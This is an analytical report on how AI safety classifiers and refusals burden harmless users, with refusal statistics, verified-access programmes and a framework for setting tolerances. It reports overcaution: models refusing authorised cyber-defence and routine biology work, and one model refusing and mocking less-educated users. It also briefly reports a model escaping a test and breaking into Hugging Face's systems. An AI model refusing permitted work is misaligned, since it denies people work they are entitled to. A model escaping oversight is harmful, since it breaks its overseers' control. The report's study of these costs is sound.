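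*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests three ways to reduce these drawbacks. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the question, which makes ambiguous answers easier to interpret. A two-stage system checks all traffic with a small classifier and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

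| System | Extra computation, relative to the earlier system | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 380 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 360 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 500 |

The savings in computation are large. Anthropic puts the final system's extra cost at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the paper's own version of the earlier system. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of 87%, but the two rates were measured differently. The 2025 rate came from a sample of conversations, while the new one is a share of individual requests to a different model in December 2025.

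The final system also refuses about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage system, but it needs only an eighth of the computation, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. Most users would probably accept that, but scientists have more reason to object, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with. The paper doesn't give a separate refusal rate for scientists using the final system.

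These rates are a poor guide to how much Fable 5's safeguards burden users. The classifiers in the two papers look for help with weapons, while Fable 5's original biology classifier flagged nearly the whole subject. Anthropic had used narrow classifiers for years, but decided they might no longer be enough for a model that could do much of a biologist's work. A refusal rate of 0.05% is therefore evidence that a narrow filter can place little burden on most users, but not that a broad one can.

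### Filters from different companies, April 2025

Businesses that build on somebody else's model often add a guardrail, a separate filter for requests or answers. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 of them in April 2025, counting the same model with different instructions as separate guardrails. The products have probably changed since, so the results are more useful for showing how much guardrails can differ than for choosing one today.

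The study reports F1 scores, which combine how many items of a kind a filter finds with how many it wrongly labels as that kind. If a test set contains only harmless prompts or only attacks, the score converts into the share that the filter classified correctly:

share correct = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The table uses this conversion, on the assumption that each set contains only harmless or only harmful prompts. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, Awesome of ordinary chatbot prompts, and SAGE of harmful requests. The delays are for harmless prompts.

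| Guardrail | PHTest prompts blocked | Awesome prompts blocked | SAGE attacks caught | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12% | 94% | 86% | 0.20 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 19% | 0.4% | 72% | 0.26 |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 1% | 82% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 7% | 0.4% | 86% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 5% | 97% | 1.84 |

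Azure's filter blocked almost nothing harmless, but it also missed nearly all the SAGE attacks. Bedrock's filter caught most of the attacks, but it also blocked almost every prompt in the Awesome collection, possibly because many of those prompts begin by telling the chatbot to play a role, as attacks often do. On another set of ordinary prompts, Bedrock blocked only about 4%. A company that tested Bedrock on that set alone would not have found out how often it blocks harmless role-play prompts.

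The two Gemini rows show a trade-off within a single model. When Kumar and colleagues told the model to reason through each decision, it caught 97% of the SAGE attacks instead of 86%, but it also blocked 30% of the PHTest prompts instead of 7%.

Reasoning also makes every user wait, including those whose requests the filter allows. The slowest guardrail, Mistral Large with step-by-step reasoning, added 8.9 seconds per harmless prompt, or about 2,500 hours over a million prompts.

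Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed, but their own results don't fully support this. Enkrypt AI's filter was faster than Guardrails AI's and scored higher on all ten test sets, so a customer who switched would have gained on every measure. However, the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, and several also helped create SAGE. A buyer should repeat the comparison on its own customers' requests before relying on it.

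## Which users lose most, and what does verified access give back?

Suppose 1,000 people each send a service 100 harmless requests a month. Ten of them study toxins or defend computer networks, and a safeguard blocks 40% of their requests and 0.1% of everyone else's.

overall block rate = (0.01 × 40%) + (0.99 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.5%

The ten specialists account for 400 of the 499 harmless requests blocked each month. Each specialist loses 40 a month, while the typical user loses about one a year. The developer could still truthfully report that 99.5% of harmless requests get through. If it stopped blocking the other 990 users altogether, the overall block rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the specialists would be no better off.

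An evaluator can find the users who lose most only by measuring groups separately. Researchers have done this for people who defend computer systems, biologists, and people who have little schooling or speak English as a second language. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from old models.

### Security defenders

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for what defenders lose because of AI safeguards. For example, if a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malicious software during an attack, the analyst has to do it by hand while the attacker carries on. Cisco sells security products, and Talos's August 2026 article gives no refusal rates to show how common the problem is.

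Better evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for this work, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs.

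Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, and other requests 11.2% of the time. But these rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than the listed words did. An analyst who avoided those words would therefore still face most of the refusals.

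Telling the model about the competition or the defending team didn't help either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models refuse more often after these claims because attackers often make them up. However, they seem to have reworded only the refused requests, so part of the drop may come from trying again. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for requests with both a claim of permission and a suspicious word, appears to be based on about ten requests.

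The three models date from 2024. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that misjudged many of GPT-5 mini's replies in Jordan's tests. Current models may refuse less themselves but have stricter classifiers around them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) that those models can still review code, repair known flaws, look for flaws in a user's own source code and sort security alerts.

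### Biologists and clinicians

In LatchBio's tests, models refused 7% to 74% of routine biology tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims, but doesn't say how many.

A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2, suggests a much smaller loss. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable 5.2's safeguards intervened.

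This doesn't contradict LatchBio's results. If a tenth of the tasks involved restricted biology, a drop of 7 points on those tasks would produce the same overall gap of 0.7 points. A separate score for each field would show whether that happened.

The evidence on clinicians is weaker still, because neither of these tests uses questions that doctors or pharmacists asked on the job.

### People with less schooling or a second language

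Some users may lose answers because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short description of the user before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone.

Anthropic's Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was described as foreign, with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. One reply described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

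All three models also gave less educated users fewer correct answers to the questions about misconceptions. A wrong answer may do more harm than a refusal, because it gives the user no reason to look elsewhere.

The researchers suspect that these refusals were a side effect of training on human ratings, which may teach a model not to answer people it might mislead. They were probably not a deliberate safety measure. The study used 2024 models, and another model wrote most of the user descriptions, which the researchers admit may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations can collect similar details. The 11% figure doesn't show how current models behave, but it is a good reason to test them on different groups of users.

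### How verified access works

In Campbell's and Poole-Dayan's studies, models responded badly to unverified statements about the user. Verified access avoids this problem because the provider changes the safeguards on the user's account, so the model doesn't have to assess whether such statements are true.

The process in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, works like this:

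1. A security professional with a paid account applies online, either alone or for an organisation.
2. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the work. An organisation that wants to simulate attacks must also show evidence of its expertise and confirm that it has protections such as background checks and secure logins.
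4. Anthropic approves the application, asks for more information or rejects it. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.
5. For most business products, an administrator then has to switch on access for the right staff.
6. Anthropic loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for those users and keeps their data for a time so that it can look for misuse.

The programme has three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Maximum users |
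|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None | 25 |

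Access in one field doesn't carry over to another. A hospital's security team could get permission to analyse malicious software and still have its questions about toxins blocked. For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biological work.

OpenAI also runs separate schemes for cybersecurity and biology. In April 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber limited the GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. Individuals can join, and Liu reports having done so in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. For biology, OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission.

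Figures on admissions are scarce. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models before it became part of the verification programme. It grew from about 50 members to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*), but the number of applicants is missing, so this doesn't show how hard it was to get in. The waiting times in the table are targets, and the average wait could be longer. AppSec Santa describes one researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, but that was under the earlier, simpler version of the programme.

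### How much access gives back

Anthropic tested its levels of verified access on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Pogorelec reports that with Defense Access, the lowest level, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on this benchmark without safeguards, so Defense Access restored only about an eighth of its performance.

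However, operations of this kind are closer to what Red Team Access is for, so many of those 46 blocks may have been intended. The test shows that Defense Access is still restrictive, but it doesn't measure how well that level serves ordinary defenders. Running the students' requests from Campbell's study at each access level would be more informative, because all of them came from legitimate defensive work. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused or blocked on work their level allows.

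Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that vetted Glasswing partners found between April and July 2026, based on reports from 33 of them (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). This total doesn't measure what access added, because nobody has published how many the same teams would have found with a generally available model.

Finding a flaw also helps nobody until someone repairs it. Blanco cites the news site The Register, which calculated from Anthropic's figures that only 516 of 5,674 confirmed flaws were listed as repaired. Anthropic says this is an undercount because fewer than half of the partners reported repairs. Blanco also cites a researcher who followed 225 flaws linked to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited at most one (fewer than 0.5%). This doesn't necessarily count against the programme, since the point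 of finding flaws early is to repair them before anyone exploits them.

For biologists, looser safeguards may matter more than access to the strongest model. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. If the ordinary safeguards block this work, a protein designer would gain far more from looser safeguards on Opus 5.5 than from switching to Mythos 5.2.

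### Who may be left out

Established organisations with paperwork are the strongest applicants. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and employ two testers with security certificates, which rules out someone who works alone. Pogorelec writes that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify for Defense Access, but a student who wants to learn to find vulnerabilities may not have such a record yet. Universities can apply to protect their own systems, but that access may not cover a student's independent project.

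The same rules are likely to be harder on people in poorer countries, where a paid subscription or a professional certificate can cost a large share of a month's income. OpenAI limits its special access for life science research to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, which could deter foreign organisations. It is not known whether these barriers exclude many people. To show this, the companies would need to publish the numbers of applications and approvals, along with waiting times, by country and type of applicant.

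Verified users also give up some privacy. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days. That could be a serious obstacle for a security firm that has promised its clients not to share details of their weaknesses.

Approval time matters most in an emergency. A two-day review is fast enough for a company planning next month's work, but too slow for one whose files an attacker is encrypting now. Verified access therefore mainly helps people who know in advance that they will need it.

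Anthropic has answers to some of these objections. It says that everyday secure programming doesn't require verification, and applicants for higher access levels can use a lower level during the review if they qualify for it. It has also announced a system that would let eligible companies store the monitored data on infrastructure they control. These measures help organisations more than individuals. For scientists who can't afford a subscription, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted places for a year, but a place doesn't by itself loosen the safeguards.

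Anthropic doesn't loosen the safeguards for everyone because making them both strong and precise enough is "a major challenge", according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to improve precision without checking anyone's identity, so a student with no credentials would benefit as much as a large company. A developer would rate each type of request on how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage could follow, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to need it.

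But the content of a request doesn't always reveal whether the user means harm. The paper's example is a request to scan a private program for common security flaws, which could come from its owner or from a thief who has copied it. Developers could use better rules for most requests and identity checks for the ambiguous ones.

Neither approach would help the users in Poole-Dayan's study much. Their exam questions needed no special permission, and the model answered the same questions more often when it had no information about the user.

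### Switching to another model

A user who meets a refusal can try a less restricted model, which limits the loss:

loss = value of the refused answer − value of the alternative answer + cost of switching

Suppose a model refuses to give an analyst an answer that would have saved 60 minutes. If another model's answer saves 45 minutes but takes 10 minutes to get, the analyst loses 25 minutes. An analyst with no alternative loses the full hour. The same refusal therefore does more harm to a small hospital with no alternative than to a technology company that already runs several models.

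Cisco Talos describes a case in which a refusal led a company to switch models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run without the same restrictions. The change delayed its response, and Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch so quickly. This single case doesn't show how often refusals drive defenders away from commercial models.

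The broadest evidence comes from Kireyev's study of public chat logs, where refusals by some models made users less likely to continue the conversation. Users who left may have switched to another model, solved the problem themselves or given up. These outcomes look the same in logs from one service.

Talos suggests a set-up that would provide better data, in which a gateway (a program between the user and the models) detects refusals and sends those requests to a less restricted model. The gateway's log would record how often the main model refused and what the replacement answered, so experts could check the quality of the replacement's answers. Talos also advises companies to track their refusal rates. To separate the effect of refusals from that of price or speed, a developer could use a randomised rollout and track how much each group used the model over several months.

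Without such a comparison, switching can make a safeguard look better than it is. If the ten specialists from the opening example move most of their work elsewhere and send 10 requests a month instead of 100, the overall block rate falls from 0.5% to 0.14%, although the safeguard still blocks 40% of the requests they send.

Switching also weakens the case for a restriction, because attackers can switch too. Talos argues, without giving measurements, that open models have closed most of the gap with commercial ones, so defenders now put up with refusals without getting a much better model in return. It names Kimi K3 as one of the less restricted alternatives, but Moonshot has since removed material about cyberattacks from the training of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. A defender who switches to that model to avoid refusals may get one that answers every question but knows less about attacks.

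## How can an acceptable cost be fixed before deployment?

Before testing begins, a developer can set a tolerance, which is the largest loss to harmless users that it agrees to accept. A measurement can show that security analysts lose a tenth of their answers under a restriction, but someone still has to decide whether that is too much. A developer that decides after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them.

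### When a block does more good than harm

Suppose a filter can estimate the probability, p, that a request is harmful. H is the harm that a correct block prevents, and C is the cost of a wrong block to a harmless user. On average, blocking the request does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right side and collecting the terms that contain p gives a threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

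For example, suppose a wrong block costs a pharmacist $5 of time. The developer fears a mass poisoning that would do $1 billion of damage, and thinks that answering one harmful request raises the chance of it by 1 in 100,000. H is then $10,000, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 10,005, or about 1 in 2,000. The developer should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because its 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful is above the threshold.

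H includes only the harm that the block prevents. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, recommends assessing a model's risk relative to the tools that attackers already have. If a search engine would give an attacker the same answer, H is close to zero and the block burdens harmless users for almost no benefit.

A filter's score is usually not the probability that this rule requires, because developers often train filters on a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real request in 100,000 is. A score of 99% would then correspond to a real probability of about 0.1%. To apply the threshold of 1 in 2,000, the developer would have to block requests that score above roughly 98%.

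### How rare attacks change the result

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a month, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.5%.

wrong blocks = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

harmful requests caught = 100 × 0.95 = 95

wrong blocks per catch ≈ 50,000 ÷ 95 ≈ 526

If each wrong block costs users $5, the filter costs them $250,000 a month. If each catch prevents $10,000 of harm, the filter prevents $950,000 of harm, so it is worth having. But if only 10 of the 10 million requests were harmful, there would be about 5,260 wrong blocks per catch. The filter would still cost users $250,000 but prevent only $95,000 of harm. A false positive rate of 0.5% can therefore be acceptable or excessive depending on how common attacks are, which developers rarely know.

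Even a filter that is worthwhile overall may be too strict, because the 526 is an average that includes requests that are barely suspicious.

### What a fallback changes

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model lowers C, because a harmless user still gets an answer. It also lowers H, because an attacker gets one too. Suppose the fallback reduces the cost of a mistake from $5 to $0.50 and still prevents $9,000 of the $10,000 of harm. Applying the rule to each pair of options gives three ranges:

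| Probability that the request is harmful | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 18,000 | Answer normally |
| Between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 220 | Use the weaker model |
| Above about 1 in 220 | Refuse |

With a fallback, the developer should intervene in many more requests but refuse far fewer. This assumes the weaker model is much less useful to attackers. If the fallback prevented only $500 of harm, it would never be the best choice, and the developer should go back to answering or refusing. Anthropic makes the same assumption about Fable 5's fallback, which has less biological capability and so can't help a malicious user as much.

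### Limits that don't require an estimate of harm

The threshold rule is only as reliable as the estimates of p and H, which may be little more than guesses for rare disasters. A developer can instead cap the false positive rate, then choose the setting that catches the most harmful requests without exceeding the cap. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the approach to hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s.

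In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for its chemical weapons filters and chose the one that stopped the most attacks within three limits on false positives. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On single questions from WildChat, the whole system's rate could be at most 5%. These limits are a real example of a refusal target because they determined the settings that Anthropic tested on live traffic. But Anthropic published them together with the results, so outsiders can't tell when it chose them.

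Meeting a cap on one set of requests doesn't guarantee meeting it on another. The filters that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on live traffic wrongly blocked 26% of the hardest chemistry questions. They might still exceed a 0.5-point cap on live traffic, because given the sample size, the true increase could be 0.55 points.

A cap also doesn't account for how severe the potential harm is, so a developer could apply the same 0.5% to spam and to nerve agents. Once the rate of mistakes is below the cap, the cap gives the developer no reason to reduce it further.

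The result can also depend on how the developer counts refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for toxins, and Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless ones. The paper scored the models both with refusals left out and with each refusal counted as a warning of danger, and the measured share of toxins caught differed about tenfold between the two methods. Sonnet 5 would far exceed a 5% cap on false positives if refusals count as warnings, but it might pass if they are left out.

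A non-inferiority test sets a limit on how much work users may lose to a safety measure, rather than on how many requests it may block. Drug researchers use the test when a new drug is safer or cheaper than the standard one, and they decide before the trial how much less effective the new drug may be. For an AI system, the test covers worse answers as well as missing ones, so it also works for filtered training data and paraphrasers, which may not block any requests.

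The margin has to be small compared with what the system contributes. If an agent improves a pharmacist's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, a 2-point margin allows a restriction to remove most of the benefit. The margin of 0.02 nats that Maiwald and colleagues used for protein models is hard to judge this way because it doesn't show whether a biologist would notice the difference.

Small losses can also add up. If users lose 1.5 points with each of five updates, every update is within a 2-point margin of the previous version, but the total loss is 7.5 points. To prevent this, the developer can compare every version with the same unrestricted baseline.

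### Limits for groups and for several measures

Losses can be low on average but heavy for specialists, so a developer may want separate limits for different groups. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a filter which judges only the content of requests will restrict some legitimate users and miss some attackers, however strict it is. It proposes a system that detects when a model is drawing on a sensitive subject, such as virology, and checks whether the user has permission. The threshold rule supports looser limits for verified virologists, because they are less likely to be attackers and lose more from a wrong block. To apply separate limits, though, the developer has to know which group each user belongs to.

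A developer with several safeguards can set a maximum share of harmless requests to block and divide it among them. If each of four safeguards blocks at most 0.25% of harmless requests, together they block at most 1%. These limits can be lower than necessary, because if all four block the same requests, the total is only 0.25% and the developer could have used stricter settings without exceeding 1%.

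Equal shares also don't account for how much protection each safeguard provides. *Security* (2018), a paper about computer security systems, describes choosing how often to run each of several classifiers while keeping the total expense within a fixed budget and the combined error rates within set limits. An AI developer could similarly allow more wrong blocks from the safeguard that stops the most attacks per wrong block. It would then need to test all the safeguards together, since one may hinder harmless users without adding protection. In Bhagwatkar's tests, for instance, adding a second filter to one that already stopped every attack only reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

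### How many tests a tolerance requires

For a paired experiment, a developer can estimate how many tasks it needs to show that a restriction is within the margin:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

Here m is the margin, and d is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction when the restriction is on. The value 1.645 gives a restriction whose true loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a restriction that does no harm overall an 80% chance. If 10% of tasks change and the margin is 2 percentage points, the developer needs about 6.18 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02², or 1,545 tasks.

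| Margin, in percentage points | Tasks needed if 10% change |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97 |
| 5 | about 250 |
| 2 | about 1,545 |
| 1 | about 6,200 |

AgentDojo's 97 tasks are therefore too few to support a margin smaller than about 8 points. A developer that wants to promise customers a loss of no more than 2 points needs about 16 times as many tasks.

These numbers assume that the restriction makes no difference on average. If the true loss to users is 1 point, the developer needs about four times as many tasks, or roughly 6,200, to show that the loss is below 2 points. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, the restriction will pass only 5% of the time, however many tasks the developer uses.

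The number of tasks needed also depends on how consistent the system is. If 20% of results change instead of 10%, the developer needs twice as many tasks. The developer can estimate how much of the change is due to chance by running the unrestricted system twice, and can reduce chance variation by averaging several runs of each task.

Setting a separate limit for each group requires many more test tasks. Suppose a developer tests ten groups with 1,545 tasks each, and the restriction harms none of them. Each group has an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Raising that combined chance to 80% takes about 3,300 tasks per group.

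Proving a low false positive rate also takes more tests than developers might expect. *Parallax* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks an agent's actions, such as writing files and sending emails. With its default settings, it blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. But a safeguard that wrongly blocks nearly 6% of legitimate actions would still block none of 50 about one time in 20. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need to test about 600 legitimate actions and see no blocks.

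With the strictest settings, the same safeguard mistakenly blocked 18 of the 50 actions. A classifier trained on malicious text rather than agents' actions caused 14 of those mistakes. Anyone setting a tolerance therefore has to specify which settings it covers and which actions count. When an agent has no tools, it can't propose actions, so the false positive rate is zero. Including those periods would lower the average even though the safeguard made no fewer mistakes.

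### A precedent from the US census

The US Census Bureau had to make a similar decision for the 2020 census, when it used differential privacy to protect people's answers. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the stakes as arguably the highest for any such system, because the counts affect political representation and the distribution of public money.

The U.S. Census Bureau set an accuracy target before it decided how much noise to add. In any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time, according to the Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements*.

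The Bureau based this target on how people would use the data. The Justice Department supplied examples that involved drawing voting districts and enforcing voting rights law. The new districts did not exist yet, so the Bureau tested the algorithm on three sets of existing areas of similar size and population. It compared many runs with different settings, then published trial data for users to examine.

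Users found problems that the target had not prevented. The data had become less accurate for tribal areas, and the errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and more uniform ones. The Bureau changed the algorithm and raised the total privacy budget, ε, from 12.2 in the trial data to 19.61 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results*, 2021). It rejected requests for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks because such accuracy would have made it impossible to protect people's answers.

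The Bureau improved accuracy partly by weakening privacy protection. Under the formula for differential privacy, that increase in ε makes the limit on how much one person's record can affect the results about 1,650 times as high. The Bureau could treat protection as adjustable, but that approach is harder to justify when a mistake might help someone make a biological weapon.

The target also left out areas with fewer than 500 people. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* warns that the published data contain blocks where children live without adults. For a later set of detailed population counts, the Bureau published margins of error that users could apply. If a group has a count of 20 and a margin of 3, the original count was probably between 17 and 23. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) reports that fewer than 5% of counts fell outside their target margins in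 its internal checks.

In 2026, the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau from using statistical noise (Wang, 2026, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*). The Bureau must still protect people's answers, so it may have to withhold figures that it could have published with noise. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) warns of losses for health research. Officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

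An AI developer could make the same mistake by limiting one kind of cost and ignoring the others. For example, a strict limit on noise in tool results would not help users if the developer met it by switching off the tool.

### What official guidance says

Guidance on AI safeguards mostly concerns how much risk a developer may accept, not how much a safeguard may burden harmless users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and plan are sufficient. None of these steps includes a limit on wrongly blocked requests, although a developer could add one to its requirements.

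Researchers from the institute and other organisations give a more detailed example. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen threshold, T. The risk estimate works like this:

1. Testers try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them.
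2. The developer estimates how much time a novice attacker would be willing to spend, and how likely the attack would be to succeed.
3. It calculates how much the model, with its safeguards, adds to the risk that would exist without it.
4. If the added risk is above T, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, it keeps testing and acts before the risk exceeds T.

This could help a developer estimate H in the threshold rule. But the outline of the argument includes no claim about harmless users, and some of the safeguards could affect them severely. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. A toxicologist whose ordinary work looks suspicious could therefore lose access to the whole service.

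NIST's draft comes closer to addressing the cost. It recommends that developers weigh the costs and benefits of planned safeguards and reconsider them if, for example, the expected benefits of the model increase. It also warns that safeguards may involve trade-offs in cost, transparency, researchers' access and users' privacy, but it sets no limit on these costs. Its list of what developers should document about their choice of safeguards includes evidence that the safeguards are adequate against misuse, but no measurement of what users lose.

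Companies' own safety frameworks have a similar emphasis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. None of those headings covers the cost to harmless users.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes the most direct recommendation, that developers report false positive rates on harmless prompts using shared tests. It also recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Reporting these rates would let customers compare products, but it would not commit developers to keeping the rates below a limit.

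### Should there be a limit when the harm could be catastrophic?

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because its tests had shown that the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes. It decided that the possible consequences of misuse justified the false positives.

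The threshold rule can support this decision. If H is $10 million instead of $10,000, the threshold falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2 million, and many ordinary biology questions could exceed it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A company that had promised to block no more than 1% of harmless biology questions might have had to break its promise or allow dangerous requests. Attackers could also exploit such a promise by sending thousands of harmless questions that they expected the filter to block, hoping to force the company to loosen the filter.

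But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. A tiny probability multiplied by a large enough harm would support blocking all of biology, or never releasing the model. Anthropic did release it, so it must have judged some risk acceptable in return for the benefits. Setting a tolerance would have made that judgement easier for others to examine.

Blocking harmless questions can also have severe consequences. If a restriction delays a new treatment, patients may die, so C may be as hard to estimate as H. Anthropic describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world.

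Anthropic's other argument, that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release, is more convincing, at least for a temporary block. Biologists could not have used the model during that delay either, so the broad block left them little worse off than waiting would have, and other users got the model sooner.

This argument becomes weaker the longer the block lasts. The broad version lasted about two months, which is within the range of the delay it avoided. But even after the August update, professional biologists got a weaker model for much of their work. Anthropic promised in its announcement to close this gap through trusted access but gave no date. A time limit would have been a useful tolerance because it doesn't require estimating the probability of an attack.

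A developer can also set a tolerance without agreeing to loosen a safeguard whenever harmless users' losses exceed it. It could give priority to a separate limit on risk, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe. If no setting met both limits, the developer would have to improve the filter, verify more users, offer a better fallback or delay the release. If it decided to exceed the tolerance, it would have to say why and for how long. Harmless users might still lose access, but they would know that the developer had measured the loss and when it would reconsider.

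### A template

The example below uses illustrative numbers for an imaginary filter on toxicology questions in a hospital's AI system. The developer would fill it in and publish it before testing.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of harmless questions that the main model doesn't answer, counting refusals, blocks and fallbacks, and the change in correct answers compared with the unrestricted system |
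| Population | Toxicology questions from pharmacists and doctors, using the same settings as the hospital |
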